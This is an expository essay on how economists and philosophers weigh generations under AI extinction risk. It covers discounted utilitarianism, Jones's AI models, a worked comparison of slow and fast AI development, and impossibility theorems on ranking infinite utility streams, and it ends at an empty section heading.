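# Alternatives to discounted utilitarianism for weighing generations under AI risk

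## Discounted utilitarianism and a worked choice between fast and slow AI development

Public choices such as burning coal, storing nuclear waste or funding research can benefit some generations at the expense of others, so comparing the options requires a rule for weighing generations against each other. Economists mostly use discounted utilitarianism, which adds up the welfare of successive generations and gives each one less weight than the one before. Much of growth theory and climate economics relies on this rule. Economists have recently also applied it to advanced AI, which might raise living standards very quickly but, in the view of many researchers in the field, might also cause human extinction.

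For about a century, philosophers and economists have objected to giving later generations less weight and have proposed other rules. Some add up welfare without discounting. Others give priority to the worst-off generation, or discount except when the future is poorer than the present. Most of the debate has been about saving, natural resources and the climate. The risk of extinction also raises the questions of how to count a generation that never exists and whether to judge fairness before or after the outcome is known.

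### Streams, weights and rates

A utility stream is a list of welfare levels, one for each generation, in order of time: u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on without end. Discounted utilitarianism ranks streams by the sum

W = u₁ + βu₂ + β²u₃ + β³u₄ + …

The discount factor β is the weight of one generation relative to the one before it. It lies between 0 and 1, and a factor of 1 means no discounting. Any factor below 1 keeps the sum finite, even over infinitely many generations, provided that welfare stays under some ceiling. With a factor of 1, a welfare of 20 in every generation forever adds up to infinity, and so does a welfare of 19, so the totals can't rank the two streams.

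The discount factor β follows from the pure rate of time preference ρ, the yearly rate at which welfare loses weight merely because it comes later. If a generation lasts 30 years, β = e^(−30ρ). When ρ is 2% a year, β is 0.549, and people living ten generations from now get about one four-hundredth of the weight of people alive today. When ρ is 0.1% a year, β is 0.970, and they get about three quarters.

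The pure rate is easy to confuse with the discount rate on consumption, which economists apply to money and goods. The consumption rate is the extra amount that next year's people would have to receive to make up for a dollar that people give up today. It has two parts. One is the pure rate. The other reflects the fact that next year's people will probably be richer, and an additional dollar does less for a richer person. The usual formula is

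r = ρ + γg

where g is the growth rate of consumption and γ, the curvature of the utility function, measures how fast the value of an additional dollar falls as consumption rises. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility, or log utility for short) a doubling of consumption halves the value of an additional dollar; with γ = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter. A pure rate of 1%, growth of 2% and γ = 2 together give a consumption rate of 5%. If AI pushed growth to 10%, the same formula would give 21%, although nobody's welfare would have lost any weight for coming later. A high discount rate on money is therefore compatible with a pure rate of zero.

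If we sum welfare over people rather than over generations of equal size, population growth at rate n lowers the effective discount rate on welfare per person from ρ to ρ − n, because each later generation has more members.

### Ramsey's objection and the replies to it

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, founded the theory of optimal saving with a 1928 paper whose main analysis set the pure rate at zero. He thought that discounting later enjoyments against earlier ones was ethically indefensible and came from a failure of imagination. The argument is that a person's date of birth seems no better a reason than their place of birth for counting their welfare less. To avoid an infinite total, Ramsey assumed a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and minimised the accumulated shortfall from it. His objection does not apply to the term γg, so an additional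 dollar can still count for less when it goes to someone rich, whatever century they live in.

The least controversial reply from defenders of a positive pure rate is that a later generation may never exist, so its welfare should count only in proportion to its chance of existing. This concedes Ramsey's principle, since it gives a later generation less weight because it is less likely to exist, not because it comes later. It also supports a rate only as high as the yearly risk of extinction, which is tiny for natural causes. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate, based on the record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species, that puts the natural hazard below one in 870,000 a year. Justifying a pure rate of 2% this way would require believing that humanity has only about a 14% chance of lasting another century.

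Another reply is that giving generations nearly equal weight demands too much sacrifice from the present one. Suppose that the present generation can make a sacrifice that gives every later generation 0.01 units of welfare. The discounted value of the gains is 0.01β/(1 − β), which grows without limit as β approaches 1. If the weights are close enough to equal, almost no sacrifice is too large. Kenneth Arrow, among others, found this demand unreasonable and concluded that each generation may morally favour itself to some extent. But this permission does not justify a weight that falls by the same proportion for ever, because it gives people alive today no reason to put the fortieth generation ahead of the forty-first.

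William Nordhaus and other climate economists have argued instead from behaviour. They say that people save and lend in ways that suggest impatience, and that a government using a much lower discount rate would override its citizens' preferences. But savings decisions mostly show how people trade off stages of their own lives, and the unborn take no part in the market. Tjalling Koopmans offered an axiomatic defence, deriving discounting from a few conditions on how one ranks infinite streams.

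Economists who accept all of these replies could still disagree about whether ρ should be 0.1% or 2%, so it matters a good deal whether conclusions about AI depend on its value.

### Jones's benchmark

The best-known economic model of AI and extinction comes from Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), he asked how long a society should run a technology that makes it richer every year and might kill everyone. His first model is deliberately simple. Using the AI for T years multiplies consumption per person by e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives those years is e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly extinction risk. All the growth and risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount c forever.

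With N people and a pure rate of ρ, the discounted welfare of the survivors comes to (N/ρ) × u(c). A planner picks T to make the expected value of that sum as large as possible. One more year of AI carries a probability δ of losing everything, a cost of δ × (N/ρ) × u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, a gain of g × (N/ρ) × u′(c)c, where u′(c) is the value of an additional unit of consumption. The planner continues until cost and gain are equal. The factor N/ρ stands on both sides and drops out, which leaves

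v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)c)

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and takes consumption to be about $40,000 per person, so v is roughly 6 today. For γ of 1 or more, v rises as people get richer, because another year of life becomes more valuable relative to another dollar. Under the rule, the planner therefore runs the AI until life has become so valuable that further growth no longer justifies the danger.

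Jones then assumed growth of 10% a year, five times the historical American rate of 2%, and a yearly extinction risk of 1%. He described the risk figures as made up. These growth and risk rates give g/δ = 10, so the planner continues until v has risen from 6 to 10. The growth this requires depends on the curvature of utility.

| Curvature γ | Rise in consumption | Years of AI use | Chance of extinction |
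|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so raising v by four units requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending human existence to get there. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 when today's consumption is 1, and it reaches 10 at c = 1.57. The results differ because, for any γ above 1, utility approaches an upper limit as consumption grows, so further growth soon adds little. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, below today's v of 6, and the planner should stop at once for every γ in the table.

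The pure rate does not affect any of these figures because Jones assumed that the gains and losses have the same timing. Survivors enjoy higher consumption forever, and extinction would take away their whole future, so a planner who cares twice as much about the future doubles both the gain and the loss. If the gains and losses fell at different dates, the pure rate would no longer cancel out.

Jones's second model makes this visible. Here the world without AI goes on growing at 2% a year, while adopting the AI brings a single, immediate extinction risk. Jones considered even the extreme case of a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite straight away. If AI has no effect on death rates, the highest acceptable risk is

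δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/R)

where g₀ is growth without AI and R is the effective discount rate, which combines the pure rate with births and deaths. With γ = 2, v = 6 and both g₀ and R at 2%, this gives 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%. When Jones lowered R to 0.55% the cutoff fell to 3.1%, and as R goes to zero so does the acceptable risk. Ordinary growth would in time have brought people close to the ceiling anyway, so AI offers them a head start, while extinction is permanent. The less a planner discounts, the less a head start is worth by comparison.

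Longer lives reverse the effect. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the cutoff for γ = 2 rises to 30.4% in the baseline and to 91.2% with the lower discount rate. Lower mortality is a permanent gain that is not limited by the ceiling on utility from consumption, and in Jones's set-up it also increases the future population. He illustrated this with a stationary world where a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling everyone's lifespan there doubles total welfare, and an undiscounted utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it.

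Jones also noted that the sum treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies, since each individual faces a one-in-ten chance of death either way. He observed that many people instinctively see the two as different. A criterion that respected this instinct might set stricter limits.

### Spending on safety, and the risk of standing still

In the 2023 model, society can only use the AI or refrain. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that AI will arrive and asked how much of national income should go into making it safer. His baseline has a one-time 1% existential risk after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. He valued a person's remaining life at about 180 years of average consumption, based on a standard American valuation of $10 million. Even with no weight on future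 generations, the best level of spending was 15.8% of GDP a year. Counting one future generation the size of the present one raised it to 29.5%.

The baseline result is high because the people who decide would die in the catastrophe. That weakens the common impression that concern about extinction depends on concern for the distant future. The figures are sensitive to the assumptions, though. Across ten million simulations that varied them, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, typically because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

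Trammell and Aschenbrenner questioned the more basic assumption that stagnation is safe. In Jones's first model, a society that stops using AI keeps its present consumption for ever and faces no danger. But nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already exist, and if any such technology carries a yearly risk, standing still is dangerous too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, depend on the level of technology. The chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X), where X is the cumulative risk, or the hazard rate added up over all time. A society that stagnates at a positive hazard rate accumulates risk without limit, so its chance of long-term survival is zero. With a constant hazard rate of only 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 37%, and the chance of lasting 5,000 years is under 1%.

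Their argument for speed adds up the same total risk by technology level instead of by year, multiplying the hazard at each level by the time spent there. Faster progress shortens the time at each level. If the hazard eventually falls towards zero quickly enough, acceleration reduces the total risk, even when it makes the next few decades more dangerous. If the hazard never falls enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave an economic reason to expect the hazard to fall. Richer societies lose less by giving up some consumption and have more to protect, so a sensible planner spends more on safety as wealth grows. Under optimal policy, the hazard can rise at first and decline later. They found that such policy generally strengthens the case for acceleration, whatever the planner's discount rate.

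The result has limits, several of which appear in the original paper. It assumes that all technology accelerates together. If safety improves on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology speeds up, the acceleration can turn a finite cumulative risk into an infinite one. The result also applies to state risk, the danger of being at a given level of technology, rather than transition risk, the danger of moving to a new level. If each new experiment carries its own fixed chance of disaster, doing the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, while never doing the advanced ones reduces it. AI development plausibly involves both kinds of risk, and the balance between them is an empirical question that the model does not settle.

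*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version under the same title, states its conclusion in terms of the growth rate that minimises risk. That rate is typically positive and may easily be high, and below it consumption and safety do not conflict. But according to a passage from the paper reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter column, faster growth does raise transition risk if the danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experimentation. The safest rate can then be finite, though it stays above zero as long as any state risk exists. The column itself goes much further and treats slowing down as almost always more dangerous. That does not follow from the safest rate being positive, because actual growth may already exceed that rate.

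In 2026 the question became one of policy. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a monthly cap on the existential risk that each leading AI company may impose, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for slowing capability gains to give safety work another year or two. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) analyses such proposals using a version of the same distinction. A slower pace adds months of exposure to existing systems and leaves the danger of each advance unchanged, unless safety research done in the extra time reduces both risks.

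Most of these economists judge outcomes by summing welfare. Jones did so in both papers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner track the probability of survival separately, but the planner who sets safety policy in their model maximises discounted utility. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare the aggregate welfare of futures that range from abundance to extinction, and they too find that high tolerance for extinction risk requires utility without an upper limit. Gan instead asks what a regulator can guarantee at every level of safety-research productivity that the regulator cannot rule out, and reports catastrophe risk and the value of AI services separately, without a common scale. This worst-case standard addresses uncertainty about research productivity and does not consider generations. These works are a small part of the writing on AI risk from 2025 and 2026, so someone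 may already have applied one of the rival intergenerational criteria to the problem.

### Slow and Fast

A small example compares the criteria on the same choice between two development paths. Its numbers are welfare levels, so only the pure rate of time preference applies to them. The numbers are invented, and the results calculated from them below are illustrative, not findings of the economists above.

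| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 and all later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (certain) | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Fast, probability 0.9 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Fast, probability 0.1 | 12 | none | none |

Each generation lasts 30 years. Under Slow, people develop AI cautiously and its full benefits reach the third generation. Under Fast, the benefits arrive one generation sooner, but there is a 10% chance that no later generation exists (the extinction branch). The present generation lives out its life either way. When a criterion needs a number for a generation that does not exist, the example uses 0. Jones likewise set the utility of death at zero, but assigning a value to people who never live is a separate and more contested step.

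In Jones's models, the planner would die in the catastrophe, so even a selfish society has a reason for caution. This example deliberately removes that reason, because the present generation risks nothing and gains 2 units from Fast. A planner who cared only about people now alive would choose Fast, so any case for Slow has to come from the weight given to later generations.

Discounted utilitarianism compares expected welfare generation by generation. A generation that gets 20 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has an expected welfare of 18. Fast therefore puts the present generation ahead by 2 and the second generation ahead by 6 (18 against 12). Every generation from the third onwards is behind by 2 (18 against 20). The discounted advantage of Fast is

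2 + 6β − 2β²/(1 − β)

Setting this to zero gives 4β² − 2β − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is β = (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.809. Discounted utilitarianism ranks Fast above Slow when the discount factor per generation is below 0.809, and the reverse when it is higher. This threshold corresponds to a pure rate of time preference of about 0.71% per year.

At 2% a year, Fast is clearly better, because the first two generations gain 5.3 units in discounted terms and all the later ones together lose 1.3. At 0.1% a year, Slow is clearly better, because the gains are 7.8 and the losses 63.7. The invented facts are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the discount rate, which the usual defences of discounting leave undetermined. This sensitivity was absent from Jones's first model. It reappears here because Slow catches up, and from the third generation on it would deliver everything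 that Fast does. If Slow stayed at 12 for ever, Fast would be better at every discount factor, because every later generation would get an expected 18 under Fast and a certain 12 under Slow.

One can also hold the pure rate fixed and ask how much extinction risk discounted utilitarianism would accept for the sake of Fast. Call the risk p. Without any danger Fast is worth 2 + 8β more than Slow, and the danger costs p times the discounted value of all later generations, which is 20β/(1 − β). The two are equal at

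p* = (1 + 4β)(1 − β)/(10β)

| Pure rate per year | Discount factor per generation | Highest acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.970 | 1.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.861 | 7.2% |
| 0.71% | 0.809 | 10% |
| 1% | 0.741 | 13.9% |
| 2% | 0.549 | 26.3% |
| 3% | 0.407 | 38.3% |

At a pure discount rate of 2% a year, the criterion favours Fast up to an extinction risk of 26.3%, even though Fast brings the benefits forward by only one generation. As the rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk, for the same reason as in Jones's second model, where AI also provided only a head start.

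The example so far assumes that Slow is perfectly safe, an assumption that Trammell and Aschenbrenner disputed. In a variant, Slow also ends after the present generation with probability q, because of dangers that already exist or that faster progress would have removed. The 10% risk on Fast includes all causes. A background hazard of 0.35% a year for 30 years would bring q to 10%.

The variant changes the comparison most for the distant generations. Under Slow, each has an expected welfare of 20(1 − q), so their loss from Fast shrinks from 2 to 2 − 20q. With q at 5%, each loses 1, and the dividing line moves up to a discount factor of 0.898, a pure rate of about 0.36% a year. Even a planner with a pure rate of only 0.1% switches to Fast once q exceeds 8.6%. When q reaches 10%, the distant generations lose nothing and the first two still gain, so discounted utilitarianism ranks Fast higher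 at every discount factor below 1.

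## Diamond's theorem: equal treatment of generations against continuity

Under discounted utilitarianism, the choice between Slow and Fast depended on the discount factor. A factor of 1 would treat all generations alike, but undiscounted totals are usually infinite if the future has no end. Another rule, perhaps one that doesn't add utilities, might still treat generations equally and rank endless streams sensibly. Economists look for such rules by the axiomatic method: they write down conditions that a good ranking should meet and prove which of them are compatible. Peter Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, found that equal treatment conflicts with a few conditions that look harmless.

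### Four conditions on a ranking

Finite anonymity expresses equal treatment by requiring that swapping the welfare levels of finitely many generations leave a stream's rank unchanged. For example, (10, 12, 20, 20, …) and (12, 10, 20, 20, …) must be equally good. Discounted utilitarianism violates this condition because it ranks the second stream higher.

Strong Pareto requires that a stream becomes better if one generation gains and none loses. For example, (11, 12, 20, 20, …) is better than (10, 12, 20, 20, …). The condition is demanding because a change in a single generation among infinitely many must always make a difference.

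Completeness means that for any two streams, either one is better or they are equally good. Finite anonymity and strong Pareto do not rank the streams (10, 12, 20, 20, …) and (9, 14, 20, 20, …), because neither is at least as good for every generation, even after swapping generations. A complete ranking must rank them. Rankings are also assumed to be transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

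Continuity means that tiny changes in welfare cannot abruptly reverse a ranking. For example, if (10 + 1/n, 10 + 1/n, …) is at least as good as some stream y for every positive whole number n, then the limit (10, 10, 10, …) must also be at least as good as y.

Whether a change is tiny depends on how one measures the distance between streams. The sup norm uses the largest welfare gap in any generation, so two streams are close only if every generation has nearly the same welfare in both. Pointwise convergence is looser because it requires only that each generation's welfare approach its limit, and later generations may take much longer to do so.

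### The theorem and a short proof

Diamond's theorem is that no complete ranking of infinite streams can be continuous in the sup norm and satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Diamond credited the result to Menahem Yaari, according to Lauwers's survey *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (2014). Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel later showed that the conflict remains under weak Pareto, which requires ranking one stream strictly above another only when every generation is better off in it.

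The proof is much simpler for pointwise convergence, which Diamond also analysed. Give one unit of welfare to the first generation and nothing to anyone else, then move the unit ever later:

e₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0, …)

e₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0, …)

e₃ = (0, 0, 1, 0, …)

Each of these streams differs from e₁ by at most one swap, so by finite anonymity they are all equally good. Generation n has the unit in eₙ and nothing in any later stream, so the sequence converges pointwise to (0, 0, 0, …). Since every stream in the sequence is at least as good as e₁, continuity implies that the stream of zeros is too. But e₁ gives the first generation more and nobody less, so by strong Pareto it is better than the stream of zeros. The conditions therefore contradict each other, even without assuming completeness.

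One can fairly object that this proof assumes its conclusion. If closeness is defined so that a unit of welfare approaches nothing as it moves further into the future, the definition already includes impatience. The same objection can be raised against *Equity, continuity, and myopia* (Shinotsuka, 1997), which extended Diamond's impossibility to the Mackey topology, another notion of closeness under which a very late unit counts for almost nothing. A commenter on *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* (Ben_West, 2015), a forum post about this literature, used the same example of a unit moved ever later to argue that a notion of continuity needs an ethical justification, and that its use in mathematics is not enough.

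The sup norm avoids this objection. Every stream in the sequence is at distance 1 from the stream of zeros, however late the unit arrives, so the short proof no longer works. The conflict remains, though, as the undiscounted total illustrates. Compare (0, ε, ε, ε, …), where ε is a small positive number, with (1, 0, 0, 0, …). However small ε is, infinitely many such gains add up to more than one unit, so the total ranks the first stream higher. This is the feature of equal weights that troubled Arrow. Setting ε to 0 reverses the ranking, although it changes no generation's welfare by more than that small amount.

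Lauwers considers continuity the most doubtful of the four conditions. It is more technical than the others, and what it requires depends on how distance is measured. Under one choice, the discrete topology, every ranking is continuous, so the condition excludes nothing. Many later researchers therefore studied what becomes possible without it.

### Rankings without continuity

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking can satisfy strong Pareto, finite anonymity and a very weak form of continuity. His construction begins with a partial ranking now known as the Suppes–Sen grading principle, under which one stream is at least as good as another if swapping finitely many of its generations can make it at least as good for every generation. Szpilrajn's lemma then guarantees that some complete ranking preserves all these comparisons and also ranks the remaining pairs of streams.

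Slow and Fast fall into one of those gaps. In an illustrative calculation, expected welfare is (10, 12, 20, 20, …) under Slow and (12, 18, 18, 18, …) under Fast. However the generations are reordered, Slow leaves one of them with 10, which is below every level in Fast, while Fast has no level as high as 20. Equal treatment and strong Pareto alone therefore do not rank the two paths, and the lemma does not show how a completed ranking would order them.

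Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra (2003) dropped continuity but required a social welfare function, a rule that assigns each stream a number, with higher numbers for better streams. They proved that no such function satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. The proof works even if welfare can only be 0 or 1.

The fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed in some order, so each generation can be matched to a different fraction, with none left over. For any real number p between 0 and 1, let the stream x(p) give welfare 1 to every generation whose fraction is below p, and 0 to the rest. Let y(p) be the same stream with one of the zeros raised to 1. By strong Pareto, y(p) is better than x(p), so the function gives y(p) a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers.

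Now take a larger number q. The stream x(q) gives welfare 1 to every generation that has it in x(p), and to infinitely many others. Since y(p) gives welfare 1 to only one more generation than x(p) does, x(q) dominates y(p), if necessary after swapping the welfare of two generations. The gap for p therefore lies entirely below the gap for q. This would produce a separate gap for every real number between 0 and 1, and each gap would contain a different fraction. But the fractions can be listed in a sequence and these real numbers can't, so the function can't exist.

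This result also implies Diamond's theorem for the sup norm. Take any stream x with welfare levels between 0 and 1, and compare it with constant streams (c, c, c, …). At c = 1 the constant stream is at least as good as x, and at c = 0 it is no better. If the ranking is complete and continuous, some c makes the two equally good, because the constant stream cannot jump from worse than x to better than x as c rises. Strong Pareto allows only one such c. Assigning every stream its own c in this way gives numbers that reproduce the original ranking. A ranking that met all of Diamond's conditions would therefore have a social welfare function, which Basu and Mitra proved impossible.

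### Rankings that nobody can write down

Szpilrajn's lemma relies on the Axiom of Choice, which lets mathematicians make infinitely many selections at once without specifying a rule for them. Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured that this reliance was unavoidable, and two economists confirmed it in different ways. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, allowed welfare to take any value between 0 and 1 and required only finite anonymity and weak Pareto. He showed that any complete ranking with these properties, viewed as a set of pairs of streams, is non-measurable, meaning it is too irregular to have a well-defined size. It follows that one cannot prove or disprove the existence of such a ranking using only the standard axioms of set theory and the Axiom of Dependent Choice, which covers selections made one after another and suffices for almost all of economics. With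 the full Axiom of Choice a ranking does exist, but nobody can define one explicitly and prove that it has the required properties.

Lauwers's own theorem, from 2010, concerns streams of zeros and ones. It assumes that a stream ranks strictly higher when infinitely many generations gain and none loses. If a complete ranking satisfies both this condition and finite anonymity, then a non-Ramsey set exists, which is another object that mathematicians can obtain only by non-constructive means. Lauwers concluded that Svensson's existence proof contributes almost nothing to ranking streams in practice. A planner who wants an explicit rule must give up completeness or weaken one of the other two conditions.

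Zame's paper also contained an error in its first theorem, which West's forum post repeated. The theorem stated that any ranking satisfying finite anonymity leaves almost all pairs of streams without a strict order. Greinecker and Nielsen gave a counterexample in a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, forthcoming in the same journal. With a small change to Svensson's construction, they obtained a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity and strictly orders almost all pairs. The mistake was to add the sizes of two sets that might be non-measurable. Zame's later theorems use this step only where the sets are measurable, so they still hold. A ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity can thus strictly order almost all pairs, but for almost all pairs nobody can say which stream it ranks higher.

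### Rearranging infinitely many generations

Finite anonymity is a modest form of equal treatment, since it covers swaps among only finitely many generations. Infinite anonymity extends it to every possible rearrangement, and this contradicts strong Pareto directly, without any appeal to continuity or completeness. Consider

x = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

y = (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

The streams x = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and y = (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros. We can turn x into y by moving its ones from places 1, 3, 5, 7, … to places 1, 2, 3, 5, … and its zeros from places 2, 4, 6, … to places 4, 6, 8, …. By infinite anonymity, the two streams are equally good. But the second generation is better off in y and nobody is worse off, so by strong Pareto y is better. Lauwers gives a starker case, in which infinite anonymity makes a stream where 99%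 of generations live at level 1 exactly as good as one where only 1% do.

Such examples suggest that infinite anonymity is too strong. But Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, argue that finite anonymity is too weak, because it permits criteria that depend on the order in which generations appear, although Ramsey's point was that position in time should not matter. They use a condition called permutation invariance, under which rearranging two streams in the same way does not change how they rank against each other.

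A ranking can satisfy both permutation invariance and strong Pareto, but it then cannot be complete. Goodman and Lederman credit this result to Amanda Askell. Swapping generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …) into (0, 1, 0, 1, …) and vice versa. Neither can therefore be better, so a complete ranking must treat them as equally good. Removing the first generation's unit from (1, 0, 1, 0, …) leaves (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). Swapping generations 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on turns this stream into (0, 1, 0, 1, …) and vice versa, so these two must also be equally good. The original stream would then be exactly as good as the one with a unit removed, which violates strong Pareto.

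One worry about accepting incompleteness is that a ranking may leave too many pairs of streams unranked. Goodman and Lederman address this with a utilitarian ranking that adds up the welfare differences between two streams and ranks them only when the order of adding cannot affect the result. For streams with finitely many different welfare levels, no ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, permutation invariance and a condition on mixtures of streams can compare more pairs. The condition on mixtures excludes some egalitarian views.

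It remains disputed whether the order of generations in time should matter when ranking futures. Suppose that in one future 999 of every 1,000 generations live at level 1 and the rest at 0, and that in another every generation's level is switched. Under permutation invariance, the mostly good future cannot rank higher. The reader who raised this case in reply to West thought a utilitarian should be able to rank it higher without being accused of caring about dates. That seems right if the streams are alternative histories of one society, because the proportion of generations living well then has a clear meaning. It is less clear for an infinite population spread over space, which has no natural order for counting people.

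### Weakening Pareto instead

Recent work has identified how far one has to weaken strong Pareto before equal treatment becomes workable. In their survey *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024) attribute the impossibility results mainly to the tension between Pareto and either anonymity or aversion to inequality. They also review positive results, including overtaking, averaging and criteria that focus on the worst off.

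Whether an explicit, complete ranking can satisfy both finite anonymity and weak Pareto depends partly on which welfare levels are possible. If welfare comes in whole units from 0 upwards, ranking streams by their worst-off generation meets all these conditions. If welfare can take any value between 0 and 1, the same rule violates weak Pareto. Every generation is better off in (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) than in (0, 0, 0, …), but the rule treats the two streams as equal because both have a greatest lower bound of 0.

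Other versions of Pareto differ in how many generations have to gain. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, studied several that are weaker than strong Pareto, including some based on the share of generations that gain. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) gives a numerical function that satisfies a version that applies when all but finitely many generations gain. However, this function may give no weight to benefits that reach only finitely many generations.

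The same problem arises if we replace anonymity with a direct preference for equality. Hammond equity, for example, favours narrowing the gap between a better-off and a worse-off generation. Complete rankings that combine it with strong Pareto exist, but again nobody can construct them. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) examines a range of such conditions and also uses non-Ramsey sets to show where explicit rankings are impossible.

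### Whether an endless future matters

All these results need infinitely many generations. If generation T is certain to be the last, the sum u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T satisfies all four of Diamond's conditions, however large T is. A commenter on West's post doubted that infinite streams are worth studying, since life will very probably end after a finite time. The reply was that expecting life to end at some date is different from assuming that it doesn't matter whether life ends.

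The last date is also unknown, and theorists use an endless stream partly to avoid choosing one. For Slow and Fast, the choice of date hardly matters. In an illustrative calculation with expected welfare and no discounting, Fast has the higher total if history ends before the sixth generation, the two are equal at six, and Slow is ahead at every longer horizon. An endless stream is then a fair stand-in for any long finite one. But the ranking of (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) reverses with each added generation, because the first stream has the higher total when the number of generations is odd and the second when it is even.

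Khan and Stinchcombe (2023), in *Intergenerational equity and sustainability*, accept the idealisation but argue that theorists have often applied equal treatment to it incorrectly. Suppose that, in a finite history, the earlier half of the generations each receive one unit and the later half receive nothing. Equal treatment requires indifference between this history and one with the halves swapped. The usual conditions miss this requirement because no fixed rearrangement of an endless stream can swap the halves of longer and longer histories. Discounting with a factor that approaches 1, over a horizon that lengthens even faster, can satisfy those conditions in the limit and still put almost all the weight on the earlier half. Khan and Stinchcombe instead define the infinite model as a limit of finite models and require equal treatment in each of those. On their account, the supposed violations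 of Pareto involve gains to a vanishing share of the population.

The conflict also need not return when the date of humanity's end is uncertain. If the yearly risk of extinction never falls below some positive level, humanity will certainly end, and the expected undiscounted total is finite as long as welfare has a ceiling. Stern (2018) and his co-authors report that Arrow accepted, perhaps reluctantly, that no satisfactory ranking of infinite streams treats generations equally. They derive an equitable utilitarian objective for a population of uncertain size. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, however, the risk can fall fast enough to leave a positive chance of surviving forever, so an endless stream is possible and the conflict returns.

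The theorem is therefore weak evidence for discounting in a world that will certainly end. It does not show that equal weights are incoherent there, because a finite sum meets every condition. Arrow's objection to the scale of the sacrifice that equal weights could demand still applies, since it does not depend on infinite streams. Khan and Stinchcombe quote an estimate by Geir Asheim, an economist at the University of Oslo, of about 10 million potential future people for each person alive today, assuming 500 million more habitable years and a stable population. With equal weights, a loss of one unit for everyone now alive would be worthwhile if each future person gained just over a ten-millionth of a unit.

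### What each criterion gives up

Every criterion for an endless future must violate at least one of Diamond's conditions. The table includes the long-run average, which *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) studies in detail.

| Criterion | How it ranks streams | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted utilitarianism | Weights fall with the date | Finite anonymity |
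| Overtaking | Compares undiscounted running totals over ever longer horizons | Completeness and continuity |
| Extinction discounting | Weights each generation by its probability of existing | Finite anonymity, when later generations are less likely to exist |
| Sustainable preferences | Add a term for the distant future to a discounted sum | Finite anonymity |
| Long-run average | Averages welfare over ever longer horizons | Strong Pareto, and completeness where the average never settles |
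| Maximin | Looks only at the worst-off generation | Strong Pareto |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism | Weights fall from the worst off to the best off | Strong Pareto |
| Sustainable discounted utilitarianism | Discounts, but gives the present no weight when the future is worse off | Finite anonymity and strong Pareto |

A planner can also use two criteria in turn. In 1978, John Ferejohn and Talbot Page proposed that principles of fairness between generations might serve as side conditions on discounting, to exclude gross inequities that even a low discount rate would allow. Lauwers suggests starting with a criterion that satisfies infinite anonymity. This typically leaves many streams tied for best, and the planner can then use a different criterion to choose among them.

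## Koopmans's axioms and why they lead to discounting

Diamond's theorem shows that some conditions on a ranking are incompatible. An earlier paper, Koopmans's *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), proves that a few compatible postulates for ranking endless streams imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. None of the postulates explicitly requires a preference for earlier welfare. With one further postulate, the ranking has to be discounted utilitarianism, and many economists have read this result as the definitive case for that criterion.

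### The postulates

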